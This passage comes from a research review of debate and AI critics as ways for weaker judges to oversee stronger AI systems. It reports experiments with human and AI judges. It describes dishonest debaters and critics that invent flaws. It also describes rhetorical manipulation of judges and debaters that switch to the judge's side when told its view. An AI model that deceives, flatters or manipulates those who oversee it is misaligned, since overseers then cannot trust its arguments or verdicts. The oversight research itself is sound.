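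Judges did well even with a single consultant, which left debate little room to improve on it. The researchers therefore don't count the pilots as evidence against debate. They wanted to study people facing an expert who could fool them, but the models of the time were not good enough at fooling people. Today's models are much better at programming, so their honest mistakes would interfere less with a new attempt, though it would still need a model that will lie convincingly.

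### Debates about pictures

The cleanest experiments on choosing evidence use no language. In 2018, Irving and colleagues trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits from a few random pixels. The network was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. They then made it the judge of a debate between two players who could see the whole digit. One player claimed the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels. The judge's accuracy rose to 88.9% with six pixels and 85.2% with four.

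The liar had to name a digit before the game started. When the liar could instead win with any wrong digit, the judge's accuracy fell to 74.4% and 59.7%. Committing in advance makes lying harder because every later pixel has to fit the same false claim.

The researchers also played an informal version in which people argued about whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. Each debater could reveal one pixel. If Alice says a pixel is green and it isn't, Bob can reveal it to prove her wrong. If he doesn't, he has in effect admitted that she is right. The judge can therefore trust many claims that nobody checks, because Bob could have checked any one of them. The researchers found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, but did not test it formally.

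In the digit experiment, players who could see the image chose the pixels, and those players also opposed each other. Researchers who revisited it in 2026 separated the effect of choosing the evidence from the effect of opposition by adding consultancy, in which one player chooses all the evidence. They divided each image into 36 cells, showed the judge four of them, and used six sets of images. They mainly measured how often the consultant, or the first debater, ended up claiming the right answer.

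When the judge was trained on random cells and the players searched as hard as they could, debate beat consultancy by 4.8 to 22.9 percentage points. Most of that difference came from consultancy getting worse. A consultant that searches harder finds unusual sets of cells that trick the judge, and this lowered the judge's accuracy by 3.1 to 22.8 points compared with showing cells at random.

A better comparison is therefore an ensemble of the judge, which averages its opinion over all 58,905 possible sets of four cells, without debaters. Debate did at most 2.9 points better than this, and less than one point better on four of the six sets of images. The opponent mostly stopped the first player from exploiting the judge. When the researchers trained the judge on the evidence the players chose, it became harder to trick, and no form of debate clearly beat consultancy. On handwritten digits,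 with a judge that could see the players' claims, consultancy reached 94.4% and the best debate 94.1%.

This result may be specific to images. Four random cells of an image often suggest the right answer, but a reader can rarely answer a question about a novel's plot from four random lines. An ensemble would be a much weaker alternative in the reading experiments, where someone has to find the relevant passage.

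### Finding evidence and exposing errors

Debaters can help a judge by finding relevant facts or by showing flaws in the other side's reasoning. The reading experiments offer two ways to distinguish these contributions.

When Khan and colleagues removed parts of the debate, model judges did worse if they saw only the arguments and best if they saw only the quotations. The dishonest debater could use explanations to persuade the judge to disregard what the quotations showed. Extra rounds of debate did not help these judges, and Kenton, Siegel and colleagues likewise found no significant loss when they cut debates from three rounds to one.

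*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compares debate with double consultancy, in which the judge hears a case for each answer but neither side replies to the other. The debaters had been trained to win.

| | One side only | Both sides, no replies | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier questions | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Harder questions | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

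Debate beat a single consultant by 9 points on both kinds of question. On the easier questions, hearing the other side accounted for 8.7 of those points and the replies for 0.3. On the harder questions, the replies accounted for 3.7. Most of the benefit therefore came from hearing both cases with their quotations, but replies may matter more as questions get harder.

There is less evidence that judges benefit from having errors exposed. It has to come mainly from tasks where nothing is hidden from the judge, and Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found little or no gain on those. The critics that Elasky and colleagues tested are a partial exception. Carro and colleagues found that debate could also correct people who started with false beliefs, which people rarely have about an unfamiliar science-fiction story.

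When a debate leads to the wrong answer, the judge's reasoning is often the cause. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which their strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer, although the debates contained everything needed to find the right one. In 11 of them the judge had made a logical mistake, and the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw that the judge missed.

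People supervising very capable AI systems may often have the evidence but be unable to interpret it. A patient who sees the scan that two surgeons disagree about gains little from knowing that it is genuine. Some expertise may not fit into a quotation. Michael and colleagues give the example of intuition built from many cases, which an expert may be unable to justify briefly. A judge with unlimited reasoning power could work out every argument from the evidence alone, according to the paper on the 2026 image experiment. Arguments should therefore be most useful to judges who have the evidence but can't reason through it, a situation that hidden-text experiments leave out.

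Anyone planning to use debate for oversight can test which kind of help the judge needs by giving some judges all the evidence, plenty of time and no debaters. If these judges answer correctly, as Khan and colleagues' model judge usually did once it had the story, then debate saves them reading, and a tool that checks quotations protects them from much of what could go wrong. If they still fail, the debaters will have to explain the evidence as well as find it, and a quotation checker cannot verify whether an explanation is true.

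## Choosing a critic who knows more than the judge

A judge who can see the question and the answer may still miss an error in the answer. A critic can point it out, but critics also report errors that don't exist, and a judge who missed the real error may not be able to tell it from a false one.

### Critics that find flaws and invent them

OpenAI has trained AI critics to help the people who rate its models' outputs. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to criticise summaries of stories and articles, then asked people to list the flaws in other summaries with or without the model's suggestions.

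Accepting bad suggestions also makes a list of criticisms longer, so the researchers had writers plant a subtle flaw in some summaries. The writers later checked whether other people had found the flaw and whether their criticisms were valid. People found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The share of valid criticisms barely changed, at 71% with help and 73% without. But people with help wrote more criticisms, so each summary got an average of about 0.39 invalid ones instead of 0.23, and 0.96 valid ones instead of 0.62.

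Saunders and colleagues also compared the model's ability to recognize a flawed answer with its ability to explain the flaw. The model was worse at explaining, and larger models did not clearly narrow the gap. A critic's verdict may therefore be more reliable than its reasons, which is a problem because the reasons are what a judge can check.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested a critic called CriticGPT on computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each one, so the researchers knew which errors the critiques should catch. Contractors then rated each critique on whether it caught the bug and, separately, on whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks.

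CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program, but it also reported more problems that did not exist. Reviewers who edited its critiques caught about as many problems as CriticGPT did alone and raised fewer false alarms, though still more than reviewers working without it. Longer critiques caught more bugs but raised more false alarms, and McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would produce the best training data.

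The right balance depends partly on how hard an objection is to check. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a later OpenAI code reviewer and give a formula for the value of showing a comment:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves an hour of work and a false one wastes 10 minutes, not counting the time spent checking either one. If checking takes 5 minutes, a comment is worth showing when it has at least a 21% chance of being right. If checking takes 30 minutes, it needs a 57% chance. A judge who knows less will usually take longer to check, and so needs a more accurate critic.

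Trębacz and colleagues tuned the reviewer to raise few false alarms, because engineers stop using a noisy tool. Engineers change their code after 52.7% of its comments, a rough sign that the comments are useful. For automated checks during training, where no engineer has to read the comments, the researchers prefer to catch more errors and accept more false alarms.

### A critic that is free to agree

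These studies gave critics to people. The 2026 experiments by Elasky and colleagues gave them to weaker AI judges, using this protocol:

1. The proposer writes a solution.
2. The critic reads it, decides whether to agree or disagree, and explains why.
3. The two argue for two rounds, speaking simultaneously in each, and cannot switch sides.
4. The judge decides whether the solution is correct.

The baseline was open consultancy. The programming tasks were 976 competition problems, and the researchers graded the solutions with hidden tests. The logic tasks were 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and must produce a new grid exactly. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed solution.

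| Task | Debater | Judge | Problems debater solves alone | Problems judge solves alone | Gain over open consultancy (macro-F1 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% | 65% | 14.0 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 13% | 14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 61% | 29% | 15.7 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% | 59% | 1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% | 52% | −0.2 |

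The last two differences were not statistically significant, though the experiment could have missed gains of up to about 3 to 5 points. The result in the first row also depends on the judge's instructions. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and verify the solution independently, which led the Qwen judge to reject correct solutions when it heard only the proposer. With simpler instructions, consultancy improved and debate's lead fell to 7.3 points.

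Extra computation does not seem to explain the gain. On the same code problems, a second independent consultant did not significantly improve the Qwen3.5-35B judge's verdicts, and it made the Qwen3-4B judge's verdicts worse.

In June 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added three pairings on competition mathematics to their online account, *When does debate help a weak judge?* Debate now beat open consultancy in five of eight pairings. In one of the new successes, with gpt-oss, the judge scored 0.750 from reading the solution alone, 0.682 with consultancy and 0.746 with debate, so debate only undid the harm that the consultant's speeches had caused.

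A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that this protocol is not adversarial debate, since the critic can agree. Elasky and colleagues accepted the description. They had instructed both participants that they could win together if the solution was correct. The experiments therefore test whether an independent second opinion helps a judge, and provide little evidence about whether a reward for winning would reveal the truth.

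### Why the critic must beat the judge at the judge's own task

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help. The first is that the critic must be better than the judge at classifying solutions as right or wrong. The table compares their macro-F1 scores. The critics' scores are recalculated from the error rates in the paper.

| Debater and judge | Judge, solution only | Critic's own verdict | Judge after debate |
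|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

In the first three rows the critic is well ahead of the judge, and in the last two it is not.

Being better at checking solutions than at producing them does not guarantee that a critic will help, because checking is easier for the judge too. Every debater was better at checking, solving 60 to 74% of problems but classifying 76 to 91% of solutions correctly. The gpt-oss critic solved 68% of the programming problems and classified 80% of solutions correctly. Its judge solved only 59% but classified 83% correctly without help, so the critic had nothing to add.

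*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) provides separate evidence that checking answers is easier than producing them. A stronger model graded answers from eight models and marked 16% to 99% of them correct, depending on the model. It agreed with 88 to 96% of the eight models' verdicts on other answers. This suggests that weak solvers can be decent critics, but a weak solver acting as judge may be just as good at checking.

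A further test by Elasky and colleagues supports the first condition. They kept the Qwen3.5-122B debates on code but replaced the 35B judge with a 122B one. Debate's lead over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3, and to a statistically insignificant 1.9 with the simpler instructions. The verdicts after debate stayed about the same, but the larger judge was much better at evaluating solutions without a critic.

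Where debate helped, the judge ended up within about 3 points of the critic's score. Using the critic's verdicts without a judge could have produced nearly the same labels. A review of 106 human-AI experiments, cited by Recchia and colleagues, found a similar problem with people. When the AI was better than the people, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone.

The reason to keep a judge is to catch the critic's mistakes, and these judges were not good at that. In the code experiments, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. For the gpt-oss judge, recall fell from 0.903 to 0.564. Critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, which explains some of the drop. Even so, Elasky and colleagues concluded that the judges were probably often rubber-stamping the critic, despite instructions to check both sides.

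### Checking an objection or repeating it

The second condition is that the judge must check the critic's objections. To measure this, Elasky and colleagues had an AI model, Claude Opus, read transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict. The model recorded whether the judge had done its own work, such as tracing the program or constructing a counterexample.

In the three pairings where debate helped, judges did such work in 78–100% of these cases, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge's rate fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 61–67% to 25–53%.

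One programming problem asks for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total, s. The proposer's program rejected s only if it was too large or smaller than n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge retraced the examples in the problem and accepted the program. When a critic argued for the correct minimum, the judge worked it out again and tried n = 3 and s = 3. The smallest possible total for three nodes is 5, so the judge could see that the program was wrong without solving the problem.

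In another case, the proposer's program printed 4 when the input was 0, and the right answer was 1. The critic named this input, though it misstated what the program would print. The gpt-oss judge then wrote a table of checks in which it claimed that the program handled 0 as a special case. The code contained no such rule, but the judge accepted the program with 99% confidence. An auditor who looked only at whether the judge seemed to check the program could easily have counted this as a success.

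The rates are somewhat uncertain because no person verified the AI reviewer's labels. It is also unclear how much the lack of checking lowered scores, because the gpt-oss judge scored about the same with and without a critic, even though it checked far less with one. The two pairings that failed both conditions also had the judges that were less capable on the code problems. With only five pairings, both conditions may just reflect how capable the models are.

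The task affects how easily a critic can mislead the judge. Critics wrongly rejected correct solutions in 0.8 to 1.7% of the logic debates and 3.0 to 10.7% of the programming ones. In the programming debates, this often happened because the critic traced the program incorrectly. One critic skipped a line that updated a counter, then repeated the same faulty trace after the proposer pointed this out. A judge can check such an objection much better if it can run the program than if it can only read it. Trębacz and colleagues likewise found that their reviewer caught more serious problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could run code and read the whole project.

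### How a few checks can make the verdict worse

Giving the judge a way to check claims does not always help. A 2026 experiment tested this with 106 questions about three invented worlds, each described in about a page. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, one honest and one assigned the wrong answer, debated each question for three rounds. The judge could not read the description, but could ask another copy of the model whether the text supported a specific claim and get the answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

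| Questions the judge could ask | Wrong verdicts, 70B judge | Wrong verdicts, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

Both judges made more mistakes with one to five questions than with no questions. The larger judge made no mistakes with 20 questions, but that test covered only 39 debates.

Transcripts of verdicts that the checks had spoiled showed two main causes. In the first, the honest debater made a broadly true claim, but the judge asked about a version of it that went beyond the text. For example, the text recorded that a government had paid a penalty, and the judge asked whether it had paid "without dispute". The checking model should have answered "not addressed" but answered "no", which made the honest debater look like a liar. This cause accounted for about 60% of the larger judge's spoiled verdicts.

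In about 80% of its spoiled verdicts, the smaller judge instead confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and took it as support for the wrong answer. Choosing what to check therefore requires some of the understanding that the judge lacks. A better checking model might remove the first problem but not the second. The experiment used one family of fairly weak models, and some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

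The evidence was hidden here, unlike in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, but a judge that can see a full program faces the same choice. It can trace the examples the proposer has already shown to work, or look for an input that would make the program fail. A critic is most useful when it tells the judge which check would settle the question.

### Why rebuttals added nothing

Elasky and colleagues also ran debates that stopped after the critic's first statement. In the three pairings where debate helped, these shorter debates led to the same verdict as full ones in 94 to 99% of cases, with no significant difference in macro-F1.

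Their explanation is that a judge that has checked a good objection rarely changes its verdict after further argument, while a judge that does not check only gets more claims to take on trust. With Qwen3-4B as judge, the later speeches changed 104 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 the other way, but the judge's score did not improve. In the pairings where the critic helped, a single critique cost about a quarter to a half as much as a full debate.

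This finding applies to debaters that were not trained to win, but replies added a few points on the harder reading questions when the debaters were trained. A proposer may also need a chance to answer a critic that invents objections.

### An audit before use

Elasky and colleagues recommend testing the critic and the judge on a small labelled sample of the intended task before relying on debate. The labels need checking too, because the team found problems in 57% of the 1,140 tasks in BigCodeBench, a popular programming benchmark. One task asked for a series of dates that included both ends of the range, so 1 to 10 January should have given ten entries, but the task's test required nine. When the judge accepted the debaters' correct programs, the faulty test caused this to be counted as a false endorsement.

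With a sound sample, an auditor could proceed in this order:

1. Measure the judge alone. Show it each problem and solution without any argument, and give it the time and tools it will have in use. A sample of 120 is enough to detect only large effects. In the Gemini pairing, the plausible range for debate's gain ran from 6 to 23 points.
2. Measure the critic on the same solutions. Count the flaws it misses and the flaws it invents separately, and include plenty of correct solutions. Datasets of annotated errors such as *FindTheFlaws* (2025) can supply material for practice runs. If the critic classifies solutions no better than the judge, find another critic or use the judge alone.
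3. Test whether the judge checks. Give it true and false objections written in the same style, and see whether its verdicts follow the facts or the critic. Read some transcripts against the solutions themselves, because a table of checks may be invented.
4. Compare false endorsements with and without the critic. Use both the judge alone and open consultancy as baselines, since they can give different answers. Opus 4.5 endorsed wrong solutions in 27.7% of all cases after consultancy, 18.5% after debate and 16.0% when it saw only the solution. Debate still halved its total errors compared with seeing only the solution, because it stopped rejecting so many correct ones.
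5. Start with one critique. Add rebuttals only if they reduce errors on the sample by enough to justify the cost, and test this with critics that sometimes lie, since a reply has most to contribute when the objection is false.

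## Protecting the verdict from prior beliefs and rhetoric

A sound criticism helps only if the judge believes it. Judges may dismiss it because it contradicts what they already think or, if they have no view yet, side with whoever sounds better. Researchers have tested for both problems by showing people debates about questions with known answers and recording who changed their mind.

### Judges who start with a belief

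In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 34 people with mainstream views about the pandemic and 34 sceptics to judge claims about COVID-19, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. The 121 claims came from a dataset whose compilers had checked them against journal articles. In the debate sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued over three rounds, one that the claim was true and the other that it was false. Both cited sources, and the judge could question them. In the consultancy sessions, a single copy argued for one side, which was right about half the time.

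Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged, at 61.4% before and 60.0% after. The judges' general views were a weak predictor of their initial accuracy. Before hearing any argument, the mainstream group was right about 64% of the time and the sceptics about 61%. For example, someone who rightly believes that masks work may reject a true claim that one kind works badly because of that belief.

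The percentages that Rahman and colleagues report are detailed enough to recalculate the correction and reversal rates.

| | Wrong judges corrected | Right judges misled |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 43% | 13% |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 42% | 36% |
| Sceptical, debate | 46% | 17% |
| Sceptical, consultancy | 49% | 25% |

Debate and consultancy corrected similar shares of the judges who were initially wrong, but consultancy misled more of those who were initially right, especially in the mainstream group. Among sceptics, the gap in final accuracy between debate and consultancy was only 4.7 points and was not statistically significant.

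Judges could partly recognise the truth even when a consultant argued unopposed. Consultants arguing for the truth changed the minds of 75% of the judges who had disagreed with them, compared with 51% for consultants arguing for a falsehood. Among judges who started out wrong, debate corrected 62% of those with low initial confidence but only 33% of those with high initial confidence.

In 2026, Carro and colleagues ran a similar experiment on ten less familiar subjects, including mirror molecules, exascale computing and supersonic aircraft. They paired a true and a false general belief about each subject with ten specific questions. For example, someone who thinks nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably doubt that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus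 4.5, and chose again. Each person judged only one debate, so earlier debates could not influence the verdict, as they might have in the COVID-19 experiment.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who read a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among the 80 who questioned a consultant. The comparison is not quite fair, because the debate group started 10 points lower and so had more room to improve. This difference has less effect on the share of initially correct judges who ended up wrong, which was 11% (4 of 38) with debate and 44% (18 of 41) with consultancy. The share of initially wrong judges who ended up right was again similar, at 35% with debate and 41% with consultancy.

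Both experiments therefore suggest that the opponent mainly protected judges who were already right. A lone consultant assigned the wrong side talked many of them out of the right answer. Consultancy also made people more confident without making them more accurate. In the 2026 experiment, their average confidence rose from 57% to 73%.

Most people who started with the wrong general belief still chose the false statement after reading a debate that included the case for the true one. Accuracy in this group rose from 20% to 44%, but that rise was not statistically significant by itself. To see whether a correction would spread, Carro and colleagues also asked 89 other people a different question on the same subject after the debate. They were right 58.4% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing.

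The questions were hard because people didn't know the facts, not because the answers required long reasoning. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and didn't have experts verify them.

### Why AI judges gained less

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges. In one condition, they asked the models for their own opinions. In another, they gave half the judges the true general belief and half the false one through the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation.

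| Judge | Own opinion, before and after debate | Planted belief, before and after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 53.8% → 60.9% |

Only three of these ten changes were statistically significant: GPT-5.2's gain without a planted belief, and the gains of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o with one. Three small open-weight models all lost accuracy when giving their own opinions. Gemma 3 4B did worst, falling from 72.3% to 47.5%, about the same as guessing.

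The effect of debate varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Among GPT-5.2 judges, accuracy fell from 16.7% to 5.6% after debate for those with a planted false belief, but improved for those with a true one. Among Gemini 2.5 Pro judges with a false belief, accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. Claude Sonnet 4 drifted slightly towards whatever belief it had been given, so debate helped it when the belief was true and hurt it when the belief was false.

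Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The models had probably learned the relevant facts in training, so they could learn little from a debate. This fits the experiments with hidden stories, in which AI judges gained a great deal from facts they could not otherwise have known.

Another possible explanation is the gap in ability between judge and debater. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close in ability to the debaters to learn from them, and the small models may have been too weak to follow the arguments. The researchers call this explanation tentative because they did not vary the gap directly, and people differ from language models in much more than ability.

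The results with planted beliefs are especially hard to interpret. The prompt instructed the model to answer authentically from its assigned perspective, but also to change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. A model that kept its false belief may have been following the first instruction rather than failing to recognise the truth.

Rahman and colleagues found nearly the opposite when they assigned beliefs to AI judges. They gave GPT-4o the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants. With debate, these judges reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for the people and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. The researchers also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges. Results from AI judges with assigned beliefs are therefore a poor substitute for testing the people who will judge.

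### How far style can move a verdict

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) used detective stories with known solutions to separate style from evidence. One AI debater accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each spoke three times, first to set the scene, then to accuse a suspect, then to rebut the other side. The judge had not read the story, and the debaters could interpret its facts but not invent new ones.

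The researchers then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal using one of four techniques:

- anchoring, which tries to fix the judge's view with information presented early
- fallacies, such as false dilemmas and straw men
- jargon that sounds professional but adds nothing
- extra length

Each technique was applied to the culprit's accuser in some debates and to the innocent suspect's accuser in others. The final set had 64 manipulated debates and 4 plain ones, based on four stories. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate.

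On average, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a plausible range of 2.9 to 14.2. If two sides were otherwise evenly matched, the one using such a technique would win about 59% of the time. Estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for extra length, but none was statistically significant. The experiment therefore can't show which technique a designer should worry about most.

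Liu and colleagues showed each debate to six AI models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. They regenerated the others until they passed. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect on people of speeches that had already worked on an AI judge, and ordinary jargon or padding may have less effect. But training a debater to win would also favour speeches that have worked on a judge.

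The techniques could lead judges toward the truth as well as away from it, since the debater accusing the culprit used them as often as the debater accusing the innocent suspect. If both debaters learned them equally well, the effects might largely cancel out. But when only one side uses them, the verdict depends less on the evidence, and a developer who rewards the winner is partly rewarding style.

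People who noticed the manipulation seemed to resist it. The 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. However, Liu and colleagues asked about manipulation after the verdict, so some participants may have called a side manipulative because they had already rejected it.

### Opposing experts in court and in public

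Levett's *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science* describes earlier research in which an expert who criticised the other side's methods did not help jurors judge whether the science was valid. Courts have long relied on opposing experts to expose bad evidence, and Levett reports that the US Supreme Court called them an effective safeguard against junk science in Daubert, a case about scientific testimony.

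In one mock-jury experiment, participants read a trial transcript in which the defence expert's research was either sound or flawed. The prosecution called no expert, an ordinary opposing expert, or an expert who specifically addressed the defence expert's methods. An opposing expert made jurors sceptical of all the expert testimony, not just testimony based on flawed research. They returned more guilty verdicts whether or not the defence expert's research was valid, and whether or not the opposing expert discussed its methods.

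Another experiment appears to contradict this. In it, 155 mock jurors judged a sexual assault trial that included invalid testimony about hair comparison. A defence expert who explained the limits of that testimony led to more not-guilty verdicts, while instructions from the judge had no effect. But because the hair testimony was always invalid, the results can't distinguish jurors who understood the flaw from jurors who doubted every expert. That would require an experiment that also included sound testimony.

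Research on public arguments about science has the same limitation. In 2019 Schmid and Betsch published six experiments on how to respond when someone denies a scientific finding in front of an audience, for example about vaccines. Leaving the denial unanswered did the most harm to the audience's attitudes and intentions. Correcting the facts reduced the harm, and so did exposing the misleading technique behind the denial, such as demanding impossible certainty. Doing both worked no better than doing one, and rebuttals did not backfire.

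These results support answering a falsehood in public, but the rebuttals in the experiments always defended the science. The experiments didn't test what happens when a skilled speaker uses the same methods against a true claim. An AI critic might falsely accuse an honest debater of cherry-picking, and a judge who has learned to distrust cherry-picking could be easier to mislead.

### AI advocates before AI judges

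In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) simulated about 24,000 appeals and found that skilled advocates also sway AI judges. They used 15 real cases from appeal courts in the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, each with at least one dissenting judge. Four language models wrote arguments for both sides, and three of them also served as judges. There were 20 judge set-ups in total, some of which used the same model with more or less reasoning.

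Each advocate argued for a randomly chosen side, so a judge that ignored the quality of the arguments would have sided with each advocate about half the time. Instead, the stronger advocate typically won 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest 63% to more than 90% of the time.

These figures measure how easily the judges were persuaded, not how accurate they were. The cases had no agreed right answer, and a judge should sometimes side with the better argument. The results also don't show that AI judges are worse than people. Suttle (2026) points out in *Judge Dread?*, an article for the Law Society of Ireland, that nobody knows whether human judges are more or less persuadable in the same situation.

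A judge can be hard to persuade and still judge poorly. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning seemed the least swayed by the quality of the advocate, but when the researchers reversed the order of the arguments in one set of cases, it changed its verdict 58% of the time. It seems to have been unable to tell strong arguments from weak ones, so its verdicts were partly arbitrary. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the steadiest judge, changed 11% of its verdicts in the same test.

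Suttle and Lillis also asked the judges to decide each case without any arguments, then gave them only the argument for the side they had rejected. Gemini 3.1 Pro with a large reasoning budget changed 7% of its verdicts, and Qwen3-32B with reasoning changed 93%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 11% when given the argument alone, but 55% when the conversation also included its earlier verdict. Evaluations in which an AI judge gives an answer and then receives an argument against it may therefore partly measure the model's tendency to agree with whoever is talking to it.

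Better legal content explains some of the strong advocates' success. When Suttle and Lillis gave an advocate a summary of the arguments from the real case, it did slightly better than an identical advocate without the summary in all eight comparisons. But the AI judges' preferences did not fully match those of experts. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on only 100, and neither gave the lowest ranking to the advocate that the AI judges found least persuasive.

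Emotional appeals do not always help the person making them. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 language models act as jurors in 500 invented criminal cases, with and without a statement in which the defendant sought sympathy, expressed remorse or justified the act. Adding the statement left the verdict unchanged 68 to 86% of the time, and it made the average verdict harsher for 15 of the 20 models.

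The AI debaters in the COVID-19 experiment rarely appealed to emotion. According to two language models used to classify their methods, the debaters most often presented conflicting evidence and seldom told stories or tried to build rapport. A judge who watches only for emotional language would therefore miss most of what makes such arguments persuasive.

### Whether models argue better for what they believe

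Debate would be safer if AI systems were less convincing when they argued against their own beliefs. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested this on moral dilemmas and other matters of opinion. They asked four models each question five times, then again in different words, and kept the 145 questions on which no model changed its view. The models then debated each other, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the winner.

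All four models won more often when they defended the view they had expressed. This somewhat supports the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie, if an AI system's stated view counts as a belief.

The advantage models had when defending their own views may come partly from the judge's prior beliefs rather than from sincerity. In simultaneous debates, the judge chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whichever debater argued for it. If the debaters and the judge tended to agree on moral questions, a model defending its own view was usually also defending the judge's.

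Separate ratings of the arguments gave the opposite result. When GPT-5 compared individual arguments without being told which ones matched the writer's views, it usually rated the insincere ones clearer and more relevant. They also cited more evidence. A judge who looks for a polished, well-supported argument may therefore favour the debater arguing against its own views.

When models could choose which side to defend and were told that the judge disagreed with them, they often argued for the judge's side instead of their own. They rarely did this when they knew nothing about the judge. Withholding information about the judge is an easy precaution, but a debater trained on many verdicts from the same judge could still learn that judge's preferences.

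### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Swapping the speaking order has the clearest support, because judges differ in which speaker they favour. In the detective debates, people were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. Each story kept the same order throughout, so the gap may partly reflect which stories were easier. The AI judge in the 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues instead favoured the second speaker in five of six pairings when the debaters took turns. Some of the judges that Suttle and Lillis tested favoured the first side and others the second.

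If the designer wants to swap the order of the speeches, the debaters need to write each round at the same time. Otherwise one debater's speech will answer something the judge hasn't read yet. An AI judge can read the debate in both orders, and the designer can discard any verdict that changes. A person can't read the same debate afresh a second time, so half the human judges should see each order.

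Swapping the debaters' positions stops position from favoring either one, but it doesn't make judges better at finding the truth. The two accuracy figures from the detective debates average 52%, little better than guessing between the suspects.

The evidence for requiring equal length is weaker. Extra length had the largest estimated effect in the detective debates, but the longer speeches also included an additional reason, so the judges may have responded to that instead. AI judges do not consistently favor the advocate who makes more arguments. The Qwen models sided with that advocate 55 to 59% of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro only 43 to 45% of the time. A length limit prevents debaters from winning by saying more, the way the critics trained by Kenton and colleagues did, but neither the detective debates nor the AI judges' verdicts show that equal length makes verdicts more accurate.

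Checking quotations guards against fabricated ones but does little about rhetoric. Debaters in the detective debates had instructions to keep to the facts of the story, but their style still influenced the verdicts. Judges reached accurate verdicts in the debates where Khan and colleagues verified quotations, but those results don't show how much the checking helped.

Directing the judge's attention to the evidence may be more useful. Among participants in Liu and colleagues' study who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. The clues in some stories may have been more obvious, so an experiment is needed to test whether the focus on evidence helped. It could require some judges to name the evidence that decides the case before giving a verdict, and compare them with judges who only give a verdict. The hair-comparison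 trial is a reason not to assume that instructions alone will work.

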